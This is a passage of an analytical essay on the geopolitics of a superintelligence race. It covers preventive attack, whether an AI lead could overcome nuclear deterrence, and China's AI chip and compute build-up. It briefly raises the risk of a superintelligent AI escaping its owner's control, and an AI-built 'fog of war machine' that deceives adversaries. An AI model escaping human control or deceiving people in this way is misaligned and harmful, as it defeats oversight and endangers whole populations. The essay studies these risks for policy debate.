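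*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous even for the leader, and rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of that race. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the beliefs of those who want the US to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. On those assumptions, it argues, a rival would have reason to attack the leader's project. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of great powers would also be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. If the owner did control it, the few people in charge could overthrow their own country's democracy.

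Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that neither built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if only the other races. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of holding back. Even monitoring that is far from perfect could give it that much confidence.

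A trust dilemma has the same structure as the RAND model when c is large. The disagreement is therefore more about how dangerous superintelligence would be to the country that built it than about game theory. Katzke and Futerman may well be right about the danger, but their conclusion also depends on governments believing in it. In their own example of how governments could misjudge this, a US government that saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own AI, and a 20 percent chance that China would otherwise build one, would go ahead.

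Their argument also only partly avoids the commitment problem. If a state promises not to build superintelligence, others can check whether it is keeping that promise while they are still strong enough to respond. But if it promises not to misuse a superintelligence it already has, they may not find out that it lied until they can do nothing about it.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Published judgements differ widely, and most are not numerical. Patell and Guest compared several and put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and a 2025 RAND study by Zachary Burdette and co-authors at the low one. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and claims that the risk of war before one state develops it is significant, mainly because of commitment problems.

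In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the RAND study, Burdette and Demelash ask which conditions would push a state towards attacking and whether AGI is likely to create them. The newsletter Import AI reads the published version as showing that the risk depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. It points out that if people who advise governments convince leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power, they may also give those leaders a reason for war.

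Katzke and Futerman think it would be rational for a nuclear-armed rival to attack if it expected to lose its deterrent. In their view, it might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. They think the leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, if it kept its project secret, or if its rivals expected to win the race themselves. They also cite a war game about AI races in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in a war game don't risk their own cities, so the game is better evidence of the temptation to attack than of how often governments would give in to it.

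Some researchers who study the same danger are less sure that racing increases it. Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could improve strategic stability in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND. If faster development showed both sides more clearly what the technology could do, it would reduce the uncertainty that worries Debs and Monteiro. But faster development would also shift power faster, which is dangerous by Powell's reasoning. In another RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr is concerned about stability in the period before superintelligence but prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

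Part of the disagreement probably comes from what people count as an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly expect sabotage, which could be a cyberattack that the victim never announces, while much of the academic work on preventive war concerns open military force. The low estimate is more convincing for open war between the United States and China. A Chinese government would have to believe that superintelligence was possible and close, that the United States would use it against China, and that an attack would stop it without consequences China couldn't bear. A government could choose covert sabotage with less confidence in these beliefs, because it would risk less if it were wrong.

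## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival might attack an AI leader, but their argument depends on the rival expecting to lose its nuclear deterrent. If the deterrent would still work, the leader could not safely conquer the rival even after building superintelligence first, so the rival would gain less from sabotage or war.

### How a second strike protects a weaker state

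A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear forces would survive a first attack to retaliate. When two hostile states both have one, neither can attack the other's forces without expecting to lose some of its own cities. This condition is called mutual assured destruction (MAD). The largest nuclear powers divide their weapons among submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, so an attacker would have to destroy all three at about the same time to prevent retaliation.

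Fearon applies this to AI in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of the 2025 Perry World House collection. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its armed forces, its economy and its alliances. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. By the same reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the leading state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

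Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which strength and skill decide the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state fighting for survival may outbid a strong one with less at stake.

Some people expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a military advantage that would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks a large AI lead could threaten mutually assured destruction. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he explains that an attacker would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers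 and nuclear-armed submarines to prevent unacceptable retaliation.

A government might attempt such a strike without being certain of success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make it worthwhile. If the strike disarms the rival with probability π, costs I to carry out, and brings retaliation that costs D if it fails, the prize must be worth more than

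(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose that I is 1 and D is 1,000. If a first strike has a 50 percent chance of working, the prize must be worth more than 1,002 to justify it. At 95 percent, that threshold falls to about 54, and at 99 percent to about 11. By raising the chance of success, AI could therefore make a first strike much more tempting, even if failure would be just as terrible.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

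Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help create a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, and might also locate every mobile missile launcher on land. Either would weaken the forces that are now hardest to destroy in a first strike.

In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment to show how quickly the danger to submarines could grow. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast as it does now. The following decade would then bring a century of progress at today's pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, sensing would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The tenfold rate is an assumption, not a forecast, but a navy that takes decades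 to replace its submarines might struggle to keep up with progress that fast.

A weaker state could respond by building decoys, moving its launchers more often, keeping bombers in the air and burying spare weapons. Fearon relies here on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which examines whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. To find every weapon, the attacker has to combine data from huge numbers of sensors into one accurate picture. Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that no computer could do this well enough, and that the defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys. Such results often concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, so they may not rule out an approximate solution that locates most of the weapons, though that would not be enough for the attacker.

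If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. Enemy submarine hunters could not reach them there, although a lake is a much smaller area to search or bombard than an ocean.

### Stopping the missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues' list of possible superweapons also includes a missile defence that removes an adversary's ability to strike back. Fearon thinks perfect defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming first strike. The adversary could use hypersonic missiles, which change course unpredictably, or weapons that travel part of the way in orbit, and surround both with decoys.

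A state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon suggests that it could smuggle small bombs into the leader's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs, or send uncrewed underwater vehicles to the leader's ports. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have already contributed to its work on one such alternative, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. These methods would be dangerous for everyone, since a government has less control over a bomb hidden abroad, and the discovery of such a bomb could start a war.

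The simplest countermeasure is to build more missiles and warheads. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Trump administration has since failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

Fearon asks whether AI could produce either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence, but a state with an AI lead might combine imperfect versions of both. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of an arsenal of 600 warheads and missile defence stopped 90 percent of the remaining 30, three would get through. Three nuclear explosions in large cities could kill millions of people, so most governments would still be deterred. But when combined, each technology could be much less effective than it would have to be alone.

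### Disrupting command systems

An attacker could try to stop its rival from ordering a nuclear strike, rather than target the weapons themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "fog of war machine", an AI that generates deceptions so elaborate that an adversary can't tell what is happening. A more direct method would be to hack the rival's command networks. In a scenario published in Lawfare, a country with AGI sets "100 million Alan Turings" to work against its adversaries' cyber defences.

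Geist also uses the phrase "fog of war machine", but he thinks such a machine could help nuclear deterrence survive, as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains. An attacker needs to know where its target's weapons are to carry out a first strike, and deception makes them harder to find. Geist's argument is stronger on this point. But deception could delay retaliation if it left the victim unsure who had attacked, or whether anyone had.

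To guard against hacking, Fearon recommends physically separating command systems from outside networks, as governments already do to some extent. Systems that must communicate by radio could combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He adds that a cyberattack on command systems would disable a deterrent only temporarily. The leading state would have to destroy its rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the rival restored control.

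Some states may be able to retaliate even without working command networks. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to help ensure retaliation if a first strike crippled the country's command. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A weaker state might therefore find automation attractive, but automation would give people less opportunity to stop a launch after a false alarm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the related worry that a race would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and tempt states to let AI decide whether to launch.

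### Why a first strike would remain a gamble

Besides countermeasures to particular weapons, Fearon argues that some things would remain impossible however intelligent an AI became. It could not break the laws of physics, for instance by travelling faster than light. It also could not predict a choice that a general made by tossing a coin in private, at least until the general sent the order. A state could choose its launchers' next locations the same way.

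Complexity limits prediction too. An AI could not reliably predict whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day years from now, because the weather depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. Fearon thinks the success of a first strike would be similarly hard to predict, since it would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people all working as planned.

Small chances of failure add up across many targets. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets would destroy all of them only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent each, the figure rises to about 90 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one faulty program could ruin the whole attack, and one intelligence breakthrough could reveal many targets.

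The attacker also could not know these percentages. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day and they can see what goes wrong. Nobody can rehearse a nuclear first strike against a real opponent. An AI could run simulations, but the simulations would rest on assumptions that nobody could check until the attack. In the earlier example, if the leader believed a strike had a 99 percent chance of success, it would consider the strike worthwhile for a prize of about 11. If the true chance were 60 percent, the prize would have to be worth 668.

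In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach much the same conclusion as Fearon. They argue that even 5 percent of Russia's or China's arsenal could do vast damage to the United States, and that most leaders would not attempt a first strike without a certainty that AI cannot provide. They also note that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world.

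In work that Patell and Guest cite as forthcoming, Coates asks what it would take for a state to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He defines this more strictly than Bostrom did, as the ability to get one's way across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Coates concludes that powerful AI alone would probably not give a state this advantage.

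### Weapons that nobody has foreseen

All these arguments concern weapons that people can already imagine. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, and that some of the resulting weapons would be "unknown unknowns". They suggest that the only state with superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

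Fearon calls this kind of reasoning "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He imagines a debate in which one side answers every proposed safeguard by giving the AI a new power. If a state isolates its command network, the AI brainwashes the network's operators. If the state smuggles bombs past a perfect missile shield, the AI detects every smuggler. Fearon argues that if people may assume any power that physics allows, there are endless threats and no defence against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get these powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

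This is a good objection to basing policy on unlimited powers, but it does not show that unforeseen weapons are unlikely. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI capable of highly effective mind control, although he considers it fanciful. His list of countermeasures is limited to what people can imagine today. But a leading state planning a first strike would also have to worry about weapons its rival had hidden and forms of retaliation it had not considered, only one of which would need to work.

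*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* offers a more specific reply that does not assume unlimited powers. It argues that if the United States had perfected intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to attack before the Soviets could diversify their forces. In reality, weapons improved slowly enough for each side to protect its ability to retaliate. A leading state that used superintelligence to automate military research might advance by decades before its rival could adapt.

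Timing is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument than imaginary powers, because his countermeasures protect a state only once they are in place. A government can disperse bombers or launchers fairly quickly, but building new submarines takes many years. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could create dangerous periods of vulnerability.

The leader would face delays too. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production and training before it can be used in war. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. Automated factories might shorten these delays, but the leader would still have to build and deploy enough equipment to find and destroy an entire arsenal. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which takes the danger seriously,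 also concedes that undermining MAD is "a high bar".

### Dominating a country without disarming it

Nuclear weapons deter only actions that a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to stop. China could credibly threaten nuclear strikes on American cities if American troops were marching on Beijing, but not if American companies used AI to take over China's export markets. As Winter-Levy told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview, nuclear deterrence does not rule out coercion.

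Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state might gain power while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, through electromagnetic weapons, advanced drones or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. An attack that shut down a whole country might well bring nuclear retaliation, but smaller attacks probably would not. Karl Mueller, who also wrote a chapter in the Perry World House collection, argues that limited or ambiguous attacks carry little risk of a nuclear response below some threshold, though nobody can be sure in advance where it lies. A state leading in AI could gain a great deal over time by staying below that threshold.

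Fearon accepts that the first states to use AI well in battle might seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. But he argues that a nuclear-armed state can resist coercion over its most important interests by raising the risk of nuclear war, or by using a few nuclear weapons. His example is North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make its government fairly safe from invasion but have not stopped richer countries from shaping the world around it.

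IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts China as almost totally disempowered if it is no longer a great power, even if the Communist Party still governs. China could lose that status while keeping all its nuclear warheads. On this account, the outcome depends on the size of the gap in AI capabilities, so China would probably avoid disempowerment if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's.

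Most other countries have less protection. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The rest must rely on a nuclear-armed ally, if they have one, and that ally may be the AI leader. A leader could therefore gain great power over much of the world without overcoming any rival's deterrent. Whether this would amount to AI dominance depends on what counts as effective opposition. Nuclear weapons may let China resist conquest indefinitely, but they do not by themselves let it stop the United States from controlling events elsewhere. If Chinese leaders care about preventing that control as well as about survival, they could still have a reason to sabotage American AI.

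### What leaders believe about their vulnerability

Mueller distinguishes the actual strategic situation from how leaders perceive it. Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack an AI project because it wrongly believed that its deterrent was about to fail. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the "mere impression" that an adversary could find a state's nuclear weapons might be enough to undermine MAD. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a state that thinks it is losing, rightly or wrongly, might consider extreme responses, including nuclear ones.

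Such mistakes are more likely because a first strike can't be tested, so neither side can be sure whether it would work. That uncertainty discourages the attacker, but it also worries the defender. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely and is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

Frightened governments may also make their nuclear forces more dangerous. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a state afraid of being left behind might diversify its forces or adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects nuclear-armed states to use AI more safely the more confident they are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. China has a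 smaller nuclear force than the United States, so it may lose that confidence sooner.

A rival may also hold back because it doubts the leader's ability to use AI. Mueller points out that Chinese leaders might not believe that Washington could control AGI or use it effectively. They might prefer to let American companies develop it first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, they would not want to disable the projects they hoped to learn from.

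## China's effort to build its own AI chips and computing power

Although China's nuclear weapons may protect it from conquest, it needs computing power to match American AI, and the US government restricts which chips it can buy. China is therefore trying to make its own, which is the clearest current case of internal balancing. Its progress tests the third premise of the ceiling claim, that rivals have the means to offset the leader's advantage, and the pace of that progress affects the fourth.

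### Restrictions from both governments

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the rules a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the new rules covered weaker chips and more kinds of equipment, and extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop China from buying through third parties. In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips.

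American policy then changed direction more than once. In 2025 the government tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and later that year let Nvidia sell it again. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its second fiscal quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have hoped that limited access to American chips would slow China's push for independence. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January, including testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff, and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers.

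By then, China was limiting purchases too. In May 2026 ten Chinese firms had American permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says they had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which was reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October. But Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

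Those 600,000 H200s are a lot by Chinese standards. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Beijing therefore left the equivalent of about two-thirds of Huawei's annual output in warehouses by not letting the chips in, so getting as much compute as possible this year can't have been its only goal.

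Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A US rule issued on 16 November 2026 tries to stop this. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule may be open to legal challenge because the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Even so, the president of the Chinese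 company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures, and it has used restrictions on rare-earth exports as leverage before.

### Designing and manufacturing the chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its current flagship, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. At the low precision that companies often use to run models, the Ascend can do 2 quadrillion operations per second, while Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion.

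In September 2026, Huawei moved the launch of its next flagship AI chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and it expects each generation to have roughly twice the computing power of the last, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. But Nvidia is improving its chips too, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about 7 times now to 17.5 times in 2027. The first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024, should be one that Huawei plans to release in late 2028.

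The chipmaker SMIC manufactures most of Huawei's new processors. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest details. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it uses an older kind and prints some layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

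Working without EUV also makes large chips harder to produce, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example that if 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips were usable, the same defect rate would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips usable. The same calculation gives about 18 percent for the 665-square-millimetre pieces in Huawei's previous flagship, the 910C, and about 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre pieces in the 950. The real yields may be quite different, but Huawei probably chose smaller pieces for the 950 because more of them would be usable.

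SMIC can nevertheless make more processors than Huawei can currently use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC's advanced factories would process 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 of those would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors.

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of circuits so that a chip holds more transistors without finer printing. It has mass-produced a phone chip built this way, according to *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. AI chips are bigger and run much hotter than phone chips, and Huawei does not plan to use stacking in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack denser circuits in 2028.

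### The shortage of memory

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. An AI chip constantly moves data between memory and processor, and if the memory is too slow, the processor is idle much of the time. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only recently begun to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, but only a small share will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

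| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei could produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia each year through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times its expected domestic supply in 2028, it would reach about 11 percent, but Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible. The exact mix of memory sources is uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative.

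Huawei's behaviour is consistent with a shortage. It has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing scarce components, according to Inc. Russia. It has also admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

CXMT is expanding quickly. According to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses, it devoted 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. As memory becomes less scarce, Huawei will be limited more by the weakness of its processors.

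### Equipment, software and electricity

The most serious gap in China's chipmaking equipment is its lack of EUV machines. It has more options for stacking chips because it can still import most of the machines that align and bond the layers, although US export controls cover the equipment that fills the vertical connections with metal. Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, earned 45 percent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. The Chinese company Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026.

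Software affects how much of a chip's speed developers can use. Nvidia's CUDA is more mature and more widely used than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. CANN could improve as more Chinese developers use it and report problems. Many of these developers publish their models' weights, and Epoch AI thinks they may also share more technical details with Huawei than closed American companies share with Nvidia.

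Other Chinese companies add to the supply. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). But developers can't easily combine chips from several makers to train one model, because the chips use different software and connections.

Electricity is not a serious constraint on China at this scale. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends in Huawei's large systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate, all 1.5 million of this year's chips would need about 2 gigawatts, less than a thousandth of China's generating capacity. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because it might have EUV lithography by then while America runs short of power. This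 is possible, but China would first need enough chips to use its electricity.

### Using more chips to make up for weaker ones

A developer can divide a model's work among many weak chips instead of a few strong ones. The chips then have to exchange their results, so the connections between them matter almost as much as the chips themselves. In a standard Nvidia rack, any of the 72 chips can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same for 384 chips spread over 16 racks. It needs 6,912 optical modules to connect them, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system.

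Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in a system due at the end of 2026. The full system has eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Huawei divides the chips this way because it can't give every pair a full-speed connection at that size. Nearby chips can communicate quickly, but distant ones share links that may become congested. The system therefore works best when software keeps most communication between nearby chips.

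How well Huawei's chips substitute for Nvidia's depends on the task. Huawei's chips are at less of a disadvantage in inference (running a finished model) than in training, because inference often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Using a performance model, Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the inference work of about three Huawei Ascend 950DTs but the training work of eight to ten. He also estimates that, for inference, the 950DT uses about as much energy as the GB300 to produce the same amount of text, while Huawei's older 910C uses roughly three times as much as the 950DT. Huawei's energy disadvantage may therefore be shrinking, at least for inference.

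Using more chips also means more breakdowns. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four hours. A cluster of 90,000 Ascends, which might do the same training work, would have one about every half hour. During training, one failed machine can hold up thousands of others, and developers may have to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

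Chinese developers could probably still train large models this way. Some Western commentators consider Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a frontier-class model. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in about five days. But the final training run may account for only a fifth or less of the compute a developer needs, because experiments and later training also require compute.

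### Which Chinese models use domestic chips

The strongest claim of a large model trained on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a delivery company. It says that it used more than 50,000 of them to train LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The model uses only about 48 billion of those parameters at a time, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule puts the total work at six operations per active parameter per token:

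6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Cunningham calculates that 50,000 chips like Huawei's older Ascend 910B could have completed the training run in about 33 days. He finds Meituan's account technically plausible, though nobody outside the company can verify its claim that training finished without a major setback. On independent tests, LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and well below the leading models. Meituan seems to have shown that China can complete a very large training run on its own chips, but not that it can train a frontier model on them.

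DeepSeek's V4, released in preview in April 2026, is a less clear case. DeepSeek optimised it for Huawei's Ascend chips and, according to Reuters, used them for some of the training. This could mean the initial training, which takes the most computation, or later stages that resemble inference. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Cunningham thinks would be enough to serve its customers and do much of the later training. DeepSeek also plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

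DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save Nvidia chips for their most important training. A study described in the Indian Express found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If so, China's position just behind the frontier still depends partly on American hardware, and better enforcement of export controls could widen the gap.

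### How much compute each country has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 15 percent, partly because they count different things.

Segal's figures describe the performance of known clusters, which can leave out much of China's computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own cluster data for China as a lower bound, because the data include only verified systems and China reveals little about its infrastructure.

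Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns AI chips by starting from chip sales and using company accounts, analysts' estimates and data-centre research. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a newer estimate of where chips ended up, based on customs records and China's own chip production.

| Estimate | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segal, May 2025 | Performance of known clusters | 15% | About 75% |
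| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Leading AI chips sold, by owner | Just over 5% | Over 70% for five companies alone |
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | Chips by destination, including Chinese production | About 10% | 72% |

Smuggling may explain much of the difference between Epoch AI's two figures. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI elsewhere estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. In the ownership data, Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total, so the world has about 20 million and China owns about 1 million of them. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises China's share to about 8 percent. These figures for China all exclude chips that its companies rent abroad.

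The gap also looks large at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. Its estimated capacity is 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If American compute grows at that rate, a sevenfold gap in national compute means that China has about as much now as the United States had a little over two years ago. Yet Chinese models are only about half a year behind. Efficient model designs, rented chips and the chance to learn from American methods probably all help explain the difference.

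### Whether controls sped up or slowed the build-up

One common view is that American controls provoked China into building its own chips faster than it otherwise would have. Another is that China was going to build them anyway and the controls have slowed it down.

Some evidence suggests that US export controls have sped up China's effort to build its own AI chips. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China after the United States tightened controls on Nvidia's H20 chip. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) also reports that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production. This is weak evidence that the controls caused the increase, because demand for AI chips grew worldwide in the same years. But Chinese developers would plausibly put more effort into using Huawei's chips when they couldn't rely on getting Nvidia's.

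However, the build-up was clearly policy before October 2022. China created a national fund for chip investment in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. Huawei first released CANN in 2018. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes how, by 2023, the government was a year into a national data-centre programme with a target for total computing capacity in 2025. Earlier American restrictions on Huawei, which disrupted its chip supply after 2020, may have added urgency, but they can't explain plans that came before them.

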